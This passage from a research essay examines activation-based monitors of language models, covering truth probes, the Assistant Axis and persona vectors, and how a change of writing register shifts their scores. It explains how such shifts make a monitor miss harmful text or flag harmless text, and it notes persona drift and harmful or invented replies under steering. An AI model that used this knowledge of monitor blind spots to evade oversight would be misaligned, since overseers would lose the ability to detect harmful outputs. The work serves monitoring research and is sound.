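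The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The last two columns give results for probes trained on other registers.

| Register | Example | Trained on textbook prose | Trained on the register in this row | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
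| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.663 |

The AUROC of the textbook probe was lower by an average of 0.095 outside textbook prose. Only about half of that drop, 0.050, comes from the change of register between training and testing. The other 0.045 is the average gap between the textbook figure and the AUROC of probes trained and tested within each of the three other registers. For example, a probe trained and tested on clinical notes reached just 0.684, perhaps because such clipped questions give the model less information.

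Training on all four registers recovered 0.033 of the 0.095 but lowered performance on textbook prose by 0.017. The gain rose to 0.061 when both probes had to use the layer that worked best for textbook prose. The variety of registers may not explain the gain, because a probe trained only on patients' questions did about as well across the four registers (0.728) as one trained on all of them (0.729).

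Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe is largely robust to register and much less robust to a change of corpus. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU. The comparison slightly understates the effect of register, because for each register they reported the layer that did best on the test questions, but for the new corpora they kept the layer that had done best on textbook prose.

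With a layer chosen from textbook prose alone, the average drop across registers is 0.160, more than the drop on MMLU and about three-quarters of the drop on MedMCQA. A working monitor can't switch to the best layer for each text, so 0.160 is the more relevant figure for a developer who has only one register to train and test on. A developer who can check all four registers before choosing a layer can expect a drop of about 0.080.

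Wording may also explain part of the drop on MedMCQA. When 100 of its questions, but not their answers, were rewritten in MedQA's style, AUROC barely changed (0.559, compared with 0.561). When Claude rewrote the answers as well, AUROC rose to 0.727. Either the wording of the answers matters a good deal, or Claude's rewriting leaves clues about which answers are wrong. Such clues would also raise the scores in the four-register test.

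The textbook probe's results on human writing varied by model. On 84 questions that members of the public posted on Reddit, it scored 0.695 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 with Llama-3-8B, close to its results on Claude's imitations of patients. With the two smaller Gemma models, it scored only 0.606 and 0.542.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activation at the affected token, but the disturbance fades within a few tokens, so a probe applied slightly later in the text is reliable again. Applying the probe later would not help with register, which usually lasts for the whole text.

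### False alarms

AUROC measures ranking, but a monitor also needs a cut-off. In the medical study, the cut-off that worked best for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. Each figure comes from only 200 texts, so it is noisy, but a single cut-off can't suit all four registers.

The effect on false alarms can be large. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless formal text follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the cut-off two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of harmless texts will set it off. If casual writing raises every score by one standard deviation, the cut-off is now only one standard deviation above the mean, and 15.9% of harmless texts will set it off. In general, the false-alarm rate after a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations is

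$$1 - \Phi(2 - \delta)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A shift the other way makes the monitor miss things. The next table assumes that the texts it should catch score three standard deviations higher than harmless ones in the same register.

| Shift caused by register | Harmless texts flagged | Bad texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.1% |
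| +1 | 15.9% | 97.7% |

Within each register the AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who tested the monitor on one register at a time and looked only at AUROC would see nothing wrong.

### Removing a register direction

One possible remedy is to stop the monitor from using register at all. If a researcher has the same texts in two registers, as in the medical study, the difference between the two average activations gives a register direction, and most effects of topic and truth cancel out. Scaling that direction to unit length gives $r$, and the researcher can then remove it from every activation:

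$$h' = h - (r^{\top} h)\, r$$

A monitor trained on $h'$ gives the same score however far the text moves along $r$. StyliTruth uses the same projection that produces $h'$ to separate truth from style when steering. Mishra and colleagues did not try it, so its value for monitoring is only theoretical so far.

The projection should help with cut-offs but is less likely to recover the loss in AUROC, because AUROC was measured within each register, where a uniform shift has no effect. That loss must have some other cause, such as a truth signal that is weaker in clinical notes or points in a slightly different direction.

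Removing register also has a cost when it carries real information. Take a monitor that looks for users in distress. People in distress may well write more casually and more often in the first person, so the direction that separates them from other users will overlap with register. If activations vary equally in all directions, and the two groups' averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, projection reduces the distance to

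$$d\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

where $c$ is the cosine between $r$ and the line joining the averages. With $d = 2$ and $c = 0.6$, the distance falls to 1.6 and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87. With $c = 0.3$, AUROC falls only to 0.91. The sacrifice makes sense if the link between register and distress is an accident of the training data, but not if the link will hold among the people who use the model.

The risk of removing useful information along with register also depends on how the model represents register. If a few dimensions describe it, the researcher has to remove only a few directions. If each genre has its own region, the averages of 23 genres can span up to 22 directions, and removing them all is much more likely to remove something useful. If register lies on a curved surface, a few fixed directions may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues also warn that register, medical specialty and the construction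 of exam questions are not independent in the activations, so a register direction probably contains a little of the other two.

A simpler probe may lose less performance when the register changes. Mishra and colleagues tested a probe that used the difference between the averages for correct and wrong answers. Its average drop across registers was 0.075, compared with 0.095 for the trained probe, and it beat the trained probe by 0.070 on clinical notes. Sadeghi and Becker found that a mean difference usually detects a property less well than a trained probe, but they compared the two on text like the training text. A direction fitted less closely to one register may work better in another.

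### Personas as the nearest existing signal

Register may also be worth monitoring for its own sake. If a customer-service model starts writing as if in a diary, something has changed, even if every sentence is harmless. The existing monitors closest to this measure a model's persona.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues had three models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role. They did the same for replies each model gave in its default persona. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across roles to the default average.

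To track a conversation, the researchers projected the average activation of each reply onto the axis. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but ended up much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

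Most of the movement along the axis was a response to the latest message rather than a slow drift. A regression on an embedding of the user's last message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but the same embedding hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice moved it away.

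*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier evidence of persona drift in long conversations. In a 2024 study, Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

Persona vectors are narrower than the Assistant Axis. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and computes a mean-difference vector from replies with and without the trait. Projecting later activations onto the vector shows whether the trait is growing stronger. *The Assistant Axis* reports that these vectors can also detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning.

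The textbook also mentions a later study that extracted two vectors for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, one per pole. A similar approach would be useful for register. If separate vectors for involved and informational prose pointed in opposite directions, that would be better evidence for a single axis than one signed vector, because a signed vector has the opposition built in.

### Are these axes partly register?

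There are good reasons to think that the axis partly reflects register. The messages that keep a model near its default ask for information, and those that move it away are personal or expressive, which is roughly the contrast in Biber's first dimension. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the default, both wrote mystical, theatrical prose. And because the axis comes from activations averaged over whole replies, it will pick up any linguistic features that differ between the roles, such as the different words used by a bard and an analyst.

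*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, gives some further support. The main axis of structural variation among replies correlated with a judging model's scores for persona drift, and replies towards the low-drift end kept more of the "helpful-assistant register". The judge's scores may simply reflect the form of the replies. To avoid relying on the judge, the benchmark also counts how often a model obeys an instruction to output only one command.

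But the Assistant Axis can't be only register, because steering along it also changes content. Steering away from the default made Qwen give itself a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering base models towards it made them say they had supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant. In Gemma, informality also seems to have its own component. The second principal component of the roles ran from chef, bartender and podcaster to synthesizer, theorist and summarizer, and it is at right angles to the first, which resembles the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues labelled these components by inspection, so the names are provisional.

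A model's position on the axis in one reply correlated only moderately (between 0.39 and 0.52) with how often its next reply was harmful. Angel and demon personas lay about equally far from the default, although demons gave more harmful replies. The two would be placed together whether the axis measured distance from the usual persona or theatrical language.

The existing data could help separate the effects of role and register. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 replies for each role, enough text for stable dimension scores, so a researcher could check how well those scores predict a role's position. A better test would vary role and register independently. The model could answer the same questions as its usual self, as an analyst and as a ghost, using both chatty and dense prose in each role. The two versions from each role should lie close together if position depends mainly on role, whereas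 all the chatty versions should lie close together if it depends mainly on register.

The answer matters for one use of the axis in particular. Lu and colleagues also prevented drift with a method called activation capping, which changes an activation only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^{\top} h - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona. It did not lower scores on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but none of these measures register. If the axis is partly register, capping may also make a model worse at writing a ghost story in the voice the user asked for. Comparing the linguistic features of stories written with and without the cap would test this.

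### Hundreds of concepts at once

Researchers at MIT and the University of California San Diego have built vectors on a much larger scale. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that they looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, preferences for places, and personas. For each concept, an algorithm learned to distinguish about 100 related prompts from 100 unrelated ones. Strengthening the "conspiracy theorist" concept made a model explain a famous photograph of the Earth in a conspiracy theorist's tone.

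The same vectors can serve as monitors. In tests of detecting harmful, toxic and untruthful text, monitors that used activations mostly did better than language models asked to judge the text directly.

None of the five classes is register, although moods such as "boastful" come close. Register could still affect many of the vectors, because prompts about conspiracies differ from other prompts in tone as well as topic. This would matter to anyone monitoring all 512 vectors at once. If every cut-off were set at two standard deviations, a harmless reply would set off about 12 alarms on average. If a more casual register raised 100 of the scores by one standard deviation, the average would rise to about 25. Measuring register separately would make it much easier to see that the extra alarms had the same cause.

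The researchers also fitted one vector to graded data, the one-to-five star ratings of Amazon reviews. Steering along it produced moderately positive and moderately negative reviews as well as extreme ones. A register vector could be fitted to dimension scores in the same way.

### What a continuous reading would add

A monitor for formality, one aspect of register, already exists. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to score each sentence from 0 to 100 on six concepts, including formal style. But the formal style probe is a classifier, so a score of 50 may reflect uncertainty rather than moderate formality.

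A developer would learn more from scores on several dimensions than from a genre label. If a support assistant's replies moved from −5 to 10 on Biber's first dimension over a dozen turns, a genre classifier might still label every one of them "customer support". The first-dimension scores would show a gradual rise in involvement, and scores on the second dimension would show whether the replies had also become more narrative.

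Dimension scores could also correct other monitors. Instead of one cut-off for each genre, a developer could set

$$t(D) = \mu(D) + 2\,\sigma(D)$$

where $\mu(D)$ and $\sigma(D)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the monitor's scores among harmless texts with dimension score $D$. This would work for texts that fit no familiar genre, as long as the monitor's scores change smoothly with $D$. If they jump at the boundary between two genres, a label would be the better guide. The medical study used four separate registers, so it can't tell us which is more common.

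However, users often want the register to change. A monitor that flagged every story would flag replies that a novelist had asked for. The monitor should instead compare the register of a reply with the register that the request calls for. The regression from users' messages to the Assistant Axis suggests that a monitor could predict a reply's dimension scores from the request and flag only replies far from the prediction.

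No published study appears to have tested a monitor based on Biber's dimensions. Any such test should include a baseline that runs BiberPlus on the model's replies alone. Once a model has written a few thousand words, counting linguistic features may be accurate enough, and it is easier to check than a monitor that reads activations. The activation monitor would have to be more accurate than these counts earlier, when a reply is only a sentence or two long and its dimension score still depends on a single pronoun.
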